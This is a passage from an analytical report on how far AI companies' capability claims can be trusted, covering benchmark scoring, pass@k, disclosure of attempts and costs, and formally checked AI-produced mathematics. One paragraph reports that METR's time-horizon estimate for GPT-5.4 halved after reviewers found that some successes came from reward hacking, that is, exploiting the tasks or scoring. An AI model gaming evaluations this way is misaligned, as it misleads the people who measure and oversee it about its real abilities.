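Contamination would produce these gaps, but so would developers choosing benchmarks that suit their models or training hard on tasks that resemble the public ones. The private tests may also demand different skills. Readers can't judge this for PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions private, and CAISI is an American agency grading Chinese competitors. The ARC-AGI-2 result is more reassuring because a separate non-profit wrote those puzzles and the result supports the same conclusion.

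### Kimi K3.1 Pro, and models that nobody can download

The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Artificial Analysis had already tested the model through the paid service when Maier (2026) wrote, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that until the weights were released "nobody outside the company can check the numbers". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks by typing commands, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claimed 65.7%. Artificial Analysis got 67%, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

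The announced score held up, but the ranking is less certain. Moonshot placed Kimi just behind Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4%, whereas Artificial Analysis had Kimi in the lead. Franzen points out that Moonshot's comparison mixes its own test results with scores reported elsewhere, under different conditions. A difference of about one point is too small to settle the order. Moonshot also reported that Kimi scored far below GPT-6 Astra on a scientific version of the benchmark, 38.1% to 68.1%.

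Moonshot released the weights on schedule, so testers can now keep private questions on their own machines or retrain the model. Few can afford to do either, though, because its 2.8 trillion parameters need at least 35 chips like the one in Google's enclave test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, and that neither finished AISI's hardest range. This is better evidence for Moonshot's general claim to be near the frontier than another run of Terminal-Bench would be, although only for hacking.

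Outsiders have no such options with a model that its developer neither sells nor releases. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks. Outsiders may therefore get their first chance to test an announced ability when another company releases an open model that has it. A success then shows that AI can do the task, but the original announcement could still have been false at the time.

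## Disclosure of compute, attempts and scaffolding

When outsiders can't run a model themselves, they depend on the company's account of how it got a score. That account needs detail because one model can earn several different scores on the same test without anybody cheating. In early 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini solved 20% of FrontierMath when it had eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could run Python code, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI's launch page also gave a score of 9.2% for a single try without Python. A reader who saw only one of these scores could misjudge another by a factor of three.

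### One try, ten tries and a vote

Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt. Pass@*k* counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. In a majority vote, the model answers each question *k* times and the tester submits the most common answer.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

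1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer about 65% of the time. The model itself is no better, and someone still has to find the correct answer. A computer can check proofs written in Lean, so a user would get the 65% success rate at ten times the price. If the proofs are in ordinary English and the user can't tell which are correct, picking one at random brings the success rate back to 10%.

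Many checkers are somewhere in between. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a user takes the first answer it accepts, then over ten tries the user gets a right answer about 55% of the time, a wrong one about 25% of the time, and no accepted answer the rest of the time.

A majority vote needs no checker, but it helps less in this example. If every wrong answer is different, the right answer is sure to win once it appears twice, which happens about 26% of the time. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the right answer almost never wins. Voting works best when the right answer is the model's most common answer.

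OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* states that, for some of the proofs the company posted in February 2026, people chose the best of a few attempts. The quality of those proofs therefore depends partly on the mathematicians who chose them.

The 65% figure assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. A one-try accuracy of 10% could also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so ten tries would add nothing. Real models fall between these extremes. With a 9.2% chance of solving each FrontierMath problem, o3-mini would have solved about 54% of them in eight tries, but it solved only 20%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a more extreme case from the benchmark's hardest tier, which has 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, while all runs of all models up to then had solved only 17 between them. Readers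 can't work out one kind of score from the other, so a company that reports success in *k* tries should also report one-try accuracy.

### Choosing among versions

A company can also make repeated attempts by testing several variants of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the months before it launched Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the site, let companies test variants privately and publish only the rating of the one they chose.

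Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. The chance that every error is below *z*σ is Φ(*z*)²⁷, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. The largest error therefore has a median of about 1.95σ and a mean of about 2.0σ, so the company can expect its highest-rated variant to score about two standard deviations above its true level. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, σ is about 6 rating points, so luck adds about 13 points, which can raise a model several places in a crowded ranking.

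Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model in the Arena under different names. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

LMArena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, so a company that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which all the variants had the same underlying quality, comparing this to calling a basketball star's shooting record unfair because he is the best of many players.

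The second objection is partly right. If the variants really differ, the top one is probably better as well as luckier, and a company may reasonably release its best model. LMArena can also remove the effect of luck by rating the chosen version on new votes after its release, but only if the company releases the version that visitors voted on, which Meta did not do with Llama 4. Picking the favourite of 27 variants also favours whatever Arena visitors happen to like, and new votes from the same visitors won't correct for that. Equal access for developers doesn't help readers, who could have allowed for the selection if Meta had announced the number of variants alongside the rating.

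### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 on 100 semi-private tasks from the original ARC-AGI. At OpenAI's direction, it used two levels of compute, with o3 producing six samples per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. Four months later the foundation tested the model OpenAI released under the same name.

| Model | Set-up | Score | Cost per task |
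|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% | About $20, later re-estimated at $200 |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | Unpublished, but 172 times the computation |
| Released o3 | High reasoning effort | About 61% | A few dollars at most |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | A few dollars at most |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning effort | 41% | A few dollars at most |

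The extra computation raised the preview's score by 11.8 points, taking it past the 85% target the foundation had set for its main prize, although o3 was not eligible for the prize. Only the lower-scoring run met the foundation's $10,000 spending limit for its public leaderboard. The foundation estimated that a person would solve the tasks for about $5 each, so even the cheaper set-up cost more than human labour.

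OpenAI asked the foundation not to publish the cost of the high-compute run, but the foundation did publish the ratio of 172. Multiplying $20 by that ratio gives about $3,400 per task. In April 2025 the foundation raised its estimates tenfold, using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro as a guide, which implies about $34,000 per task.

The foundation also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allow this, but nobody had tested how much it helped by running a version without that training. Readers were not told how OpenAI reduced 1,024 samples to the two guesses the test allows, so they couldn't tell whether it had picked the most common answers or had some way of recognising a good one.

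OpenAI later told the foundation that the released o3 used less computation than the preview and was not directly trained on ARC-AGI tasks, so customers got a system that scored at least 26 points below the December headline score. The foundation's disclosures make this gap easier to interpret than the one on FrontierMath, where OpenAI had mentioned only "aggressive" computation. A careful reader in December could already have seen that the 87.5% came from a specially trained system with an enormous budget, and that an affordable product would probably do worse.

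### When a weak harness hides an ability

A model can look better or worse than customers will find it, depending on whether the test settings are generous or poor. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges in a harness with compaction, which keeps task-relevant information when the record of a run grows too long. A tester using a harness without compaction would have underestimated what the model could do.

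The token budget can have a similar effect. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the best score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

Sometimes an attempt fails because the harness breaks. *h1* (2026), a study of a theorem-proving system, gave the system 16 attempts at Erdős problem 125, and every one ended in a timeout error in the Lean software. The study counts these as failures, which is the honest way to score the whole system, but they are poor evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

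A harness or task can also make a model look more capable than it is, by letting it take shortcuts. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a person that long, at a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers given only the final number would not have known how much it depended on the reviewers' judgement.

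OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim. To show the best a model can do, testers should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either a shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen beforehand. A company can mislead readers by mixing these approaches, for instance by comparing its own model in a custom harness with a rival's model in a plain one.

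OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models in Codex, its own programming tool, at least as a baseline. It has a stake in this advice because a stronger harness improves launch results. But a stronger harness also makes dangerous abilities, such as hacking, easier to find, which can make it harder for OpenAI to show that a model is safe to release. On balance, the advice seems sound, provided that testers say which harness they used.

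OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. For example, if each attempt costs $200 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $2,000 on average.

### How many problems were tried

The same arithmetic applies to announcements that AI has solved open problems in mathematics. Readers need the number of failures as well as successes to judge how the model would do on their own problem.

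*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a Google DeepMind report from May, gives both the number of problems attempted and the number solved. Its agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (8.9%). Because the 353 were all the open Erdős problems in a public collection of formally stated conjectures, the company could not pick only promising ones, and readers can look up those the agent failed to solve.

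The cost is less clear. The report mentions "a few hundred dollars per problem", but *h1* notes that the published cost figures cover only successful attempts, and that those for the best agent leave out the cost of AlphaProof, a separate Google theorem prover that it uses. At $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, where GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems on a budget of $300 each, the same calculation gives up to $10,200 per solution. The reported cost of the same system could therefore be a few hundred dollars or more than ten thousand per solved problem, depending on whether failed attempts are counted.

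It is not always clear which denominator a success rate should use. In an earlier Google study, an AI system attempted 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's database listed as open, and human experts then checked its candidate solutions. The study counted 13 problems as addressed, or 1.9%. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the same study for a rate of 6.5%, because 13 of the 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Only five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new, or 0.7% of the 700 problems, because the system had found the other eight in the literature. Jiang and colleagues point out that 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for proofs, and that nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

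OpenAI's disclosures improved over the autumn of 2026. When it announced ten results in August, it gave no count of failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, then confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. On 8 September the company announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. This time it said it had tried all the open problems in the same prize series, plus a few others. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems".

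The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an independent group of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, that OpenAI consults. It asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated mathematical results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that, for each result, the company publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommends that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and state how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

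A week later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

| | Google DeepMind, May 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 353 Erdős problems | About 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 9 solved | 372, of which 63% fully solved |
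| System | An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | An unreleased internal model |
| Stated cost | A few hundred dollars per problem | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result |
| Computer-checked proofs | All | 42% |

OpenAI's overall rate is about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls the release "insanely impressive" but notes that the rate is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Neither figure can be fairly compared with Google DeepMind's 2.5%, because the problems were different. Google DeepMind's smaller report is easier to interpret because anyone can inspect its list of 353 problems, but OpenAI's larger one is stronger evidence that its model can solve important problems.

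The stated average of three hours again covers only the attempts that produced results. If the unsuccessful attempts also took three hours on average, the model spent about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress. The average can also hide results that took much longer. OpenAI said that its most celebrated result, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where nobody had been able to before, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

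*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This disclosure is useful because it rules out a large team of agents or a mathematician giving hints along the way. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems, so readers can't check the claim for the rest. The company has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and the public repository records the changes.

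OpenAI disclosed some of the information on AGMAI's list. It gave the number of problems tried, which is the most important number, and an average cost, but it gave prompts and reasoning for under 3% of the problems. It also declined AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* argues that such tests help the company develop tools for science faster.

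### Reporting standards and how often people follow them

AGMAI's recommendations apply only to mathematics. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes a more general checklist, VERSIO-AI, for academic papers that test language models. Its 13 items cover details such as the model version and settings. Of the papers the study examined in full, only 18.4% stated when the test took place. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on. In abstracts, which many more people read, the figure was 2.2%.

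Small omissions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a test that gets nine settings slightly wrong, each preserving 90% of the model's performance. If the effects are independent, the model achieves 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its full performance. They acknowledge that real effects overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a paper titled "AI fails at diagnosis" might really be about an old model with its reasoning turned off.

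These papers predate the checklist, so the percentages show how much it is needed rather than how well anyone complies with it. They also cover academics, who have less reason than companies to make a model look good.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) also examined company reports in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a system that combines information about models and benchmarks with test results from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that records results in a common format. Of the results they analysed, which covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and developers none.

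The audit may somewhat overstate how many settings go undisclosed, because the database might omit some that companies mention in long technical reports. But other findings suggest that the missing details matter. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, scores came from only one source. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in just over half of cases, and readers can't tell why without the settings.

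Government testers have begun to agree on similar rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, has a guide for outside evaluators who run automated tests. *Best Practice* recommends that they record any change they make to the prompts or scoring between runs, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see how many prompts a tester had tried.

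The proposals differ on how much to demand. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals and funders to require their checklist. Reuel and colleagues accept partly completed records, because earlier forms that people had to fill in by hand never caught on. Enforcement could work for academic papers, since journals can reject them, but companies can publish launch posts without an editor's approval. So far, companies seem to be disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions.

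### What disclosure would give away

Companies have some good reasons to withhold these details. A competitor could use a detailed record of a model's reasoning to train its own model, and a well-designed harness may have taken months to build. Token counts and costs can give clues about how a system works. Publishing the harness from a hacking test might also help attackers. OpenAI's playbook makes its reporting recommendations subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns".

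These reasons apply much less to the information readers need most, which is the number of problems tried, the number of attempts at each, the total budget and the rule for choosing an answer. These details reveal very little about how to build a model. When OpenAI gave its figure of about 4,000 problems, rivals learned roughly how often its model succeeds, but not how to match it. First Proof published its entrants' code, logs and costs, and companies entered anyway. Companies more likely withhold these details because "372 problems" sounds better than a success rate of 9%.

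Disclosure can also protect a company. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and says the company did not answer directly for some time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has sections on how the company found the proof and on concurrent work. A dated log of prompts, shown to a neutral mathematician on the first day, would have answered his question without revealing anything to a competitor.

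Readers still have to trust the company's count. If OpenAI had tried 8,000 problems instead of about 4,000, nobody outside the company could have known. A company could reduce this doubt by publishing a hash of its problem list before starting and releasing the list with the results, or by letting an outside evaluator read the logs. Neither step would rule out an undisclosed earlier run, but an employee or evaluator with access to the computing records could expose one.

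## Results that outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can check some results without trusting whoever produced them. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat guessed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 4,294,967,297, the number for n = 5, equals 641 × 6,700,417. Euler needed ingenuity to find those factors, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, and the check doesn't depend on how he found them.

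A company that announces such a result usually also claims that its model found it with a certain amount of human help and computation, and that nobody had found it before. The multiplication confirms the result but none of these claims.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Claude helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra, as Antipov reported in *87 лет загадки* (2026). The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its partial derivatives form a grid with rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1), whose determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. The map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. According to the conjecture, any map whose determinant is a constant other than zero can be undone by another map of the same kind.

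To check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a reader computes the Jacobian determinant and confirms that every term containing a variable cancels. The reader then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same point, which means it has no inverse. A free algebra program can do both. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the check is extremely quick, whereas a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. The counterexample is in three dimensions and can be extended to any higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged.

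### The unit distance proof

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős chose the grid's spacing carefully and got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same would hold for the best possible arrangement. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

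Outsiders have to check the argument for this counterexample, because nobody can draw it and count. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a version with a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^δ reaches 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, later raised δ to 0.014, but the claim is still about infinitely many arrangements, so counting can't verify it.

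The argument starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems whose members form a regular grid, or lattice, in many dimensions. It then projected part of that lattice onto the plane. In the mathematicians' version, one new lemma shows that the projected points have enough unit distances if the lattice has enough members of size 1 in every coordinate. Another new lemma uses a counting argument to show that suitable number systems have enough such members. Number theorists already knew that these systems exist.

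An expert in that theory therefore had little new material to check. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to check the proof because he knew the theory. Litt reports that he was soon convinced. The nine signatures do not represent nine independent checks, because Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail. But the group also rewrote the proof, which tests it more thoroughly than reading does. Sawin noticed, for example, that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. Thomas Bloom, who had publicly rebuked OpenAI over the Erdős posts in October 2025, called the original proof "completely valid".

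OpenAI released the proof, the mathematicians' paper and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. It said the model was general-purpose, with no special mathematical training and no scaffolding for searching through proof strategies. According to a footnote in the mathematicians' paper, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. However, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert had seen the model's original output. The mathematicians could vouch for the proof, but they presumably relied on OpenAI's account of its origin.

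Gowers's commentary suggests why the exact prompt matters. He would measure a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert needs to reconstruct it. An expert who lacks *k* yes-or-no hints can try all 2ᵏ combinations, so a rough measure is 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time the rest of the work takes. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, which is a single yes-or-no choice. It was worth more than usual because nearly everyone believed Erdős, and Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. A prompt that included this hint would have given away part of the discovery. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's team asked whether Erdős was right, which leaves both answers open.

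The effort behind the result is harder to judge. The model solved the unit distance problem while OpenAI was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems", and the company did not say in its announcement how many problems the collection contained. OpenAI later ran its models on the unit distance problem again with varying amounts of computation and published the success rates. Those rates cover only that problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it.

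The proof was new, but Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, told Scientific American that the literature contained ideas very similar to some in the proof, and that the model had not credited them. Wood said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of the earlier work.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A computer can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, or that no expert has time to read. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) favours the language Lean mainly for Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few standard axioms. The same test applies whether the author is a professor or a language model that states false claims confidently.

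Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But the formal version uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement and would also accept a very short disproof. A company could then truthfully announce a computer-checked disproof, even though the statement it disproved was not Fermat's Last Theorem.

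The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves less than the paper claims. Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In another case, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the Lean statement leaves out a consequence that the paper draws about the group it constructs.

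The formalised part of the release has held up well so far. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the errors found within a day, and none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. At the time of the release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that formalisation had revealed no errors by the model but a few in the existing literature.

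How much a person must read to trust a statement depends little on the length of its proof. The table uses figures from Xena, Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) and the audit site Go Check Yourself.

| Theorem | Lean code beyond Mathlib | What a reader must trust about the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines | A definition that Mathlib held before the proof existed |
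| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (disproved) | About 328,000 lines | A statement adapted from Mathlib's version |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not in Mathlib |
| Invariant subspace problem | 3,753 lines | A short statement built from Mathlib's definitions |

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function equals zero, is the extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof in November 2026, as reported in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Every checking program run on the proof has accepted it, although nobody yet understands why the argument works. Human reviewers had approved Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude began, so the two could not have changed it to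 suit their proof. The code doesn't show who deserves the credit, and readers have only Alpöge's word for it. He writes, "I guided us to the right situation", and adds that Claude was far ahead near the end.

Outsiders also need expensive hardware to check very large proofs without the company's help. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

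Lean itself has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. Independent checking programs reduce this risk because they are unlikely to have the same bug.

### Two disproofs from December 2026

A mistake in a formal statement usually makes it false, and nobody can prove a false statement. Xena therefore considers a proof the best evidence that the definitions in the classification of finite simple groups are right. A disproof, however, may succeed only because a mistake made the statement easy to refute.

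Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem could have gone wrong in this way. In ordinary space, a rotation keeps the points on its axis on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic published a paper with a counterexample, which is five pages long, according to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

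Mathematicians had known since the 1980s of counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. If the Lean code had allowed any Banach space, it would only have repeated an old result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every term in the formal statement and found that it does concern Hilbert spaces. The auditors then removed the word "closed", which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered version. They also rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate checking programs accepted it. The audit is unsigned, but this matters little because sceptics can repeat it using the exact files and versions it lists.

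The result contradicts two 2023 preprints that argued that every such operator has an invariant subspace. One was by Per Enflo, who had built one of the Banach-space counterexamples.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came two days later. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them, and they are smoothly equivalent if some such map is smooth in both directions. The function y = x³ is smooth in only one direction, because its inverse has a vertical slope at zero. An exotic four-sphere has the same topology as the ordinary one but isn't smoothly equivalent to it. Outsiders can't confirm this disproof by trying two points, as they can with the Jacobian counterexample, because the proof has to show that no map between the two spheres is smooth in both directions.

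OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the lead paper distinguishes the spheres using Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof reaches the main conclusion by a different route. The Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

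Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomed the result because the lead paper builds on Morrison's own earlier work. The lead paper's argument has no Lean proof yet, so Morrison joked that "maybe it is nonsense" and started a public project to write one. The phrase "checked in Lean" therefore does not mean that a computer has checked the lead paper.

杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that OpenAI had not run the Lean check when it added the files to its public collection. But a separate public build accepted the proof, with only standard axioms and no skipped steps. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compared the main statement with the standard conjecture. The code requires the counterexample to have the topology of a four-sphere but not be smoothly equivalent to it, which is what the conjecture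 forbids. As of 5 December, the auditors had not read every intermediate definition or run the proof themselves.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In biology, a finding can be real even when people disagree about almost everything else in its announcement. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that cuts the DNA of viruses and that scientists have adapted for editing genes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR.

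Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that the team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

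Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen team's work did not reach the agents through training or the biology team. The two groups may also have found the same thing independently while searching similar databases.

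But Anthropic's reply doesn't address the explanation Mestre considers more likely. A biologist who had never heard of the Copenhagen work could still have told the agents which genes to look near, and the sequences they found wouldn't show whether this had happened. Mestre's objection is also incomplete, because the resemblance between the two findings is weak evidence of how either group reached its own.

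Other biologists can examine the DNA sequences and judge whether they resemble CRISPR. They would need laboratory experiments to learn what the system does, which was still unknown in early October. Novelty is harder to check than it was for the Erdős problems, where anyone could look up the published solutions, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished and a literature search would not have found it. A neutral biologist could compare the dated records of that work with Anthropic's instructions to the agents. Broad instructions would make Anthropic's account much more believable, while instructions that listed promising genes would support Mestre.

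### Which of the four conditions these results meet

A mathematical result that outsiders can check meets the first two conditions very well. A false theorem would almost certainly fail the check, provided the formal statement is right, and anyone can run the check without the company's permission. The third condition, that the tester reports the result whatever the outcome, hardly matters for a single valid proof. The enzyme system meets the first condition less well, because its resemblance to CRISPR is a matter of judgement until somebody tests what the system does.

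The last condition, that the check tests the claim as worded, causes the most trouble. A proof checker can test the claim "The conjecture is false", but "Our model disproved the conjecture autonomously" also makes claims about who did the work and with how much help, which no proof checker can test.

Readers also can't tell from a finished proof how much it cost to produce. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, far more than most of the company's October results.

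A single success also gives little information about how often the system would succeed again. Even if a company could show that its model tried a problem exactly once and solved it, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on that problem would run from 2.5% to 100%.

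## What has changed experts' minds

An expert can revise their belief in a claim, their trust in the company behind it, or their expectations of AI in general without revising the other two. A mathematician who reads the unit distance proof and finds no mistake has good reason to believe that Erdős was wrong, but may still distrust OpenAI, and may expect a great deal or very little from its next model.

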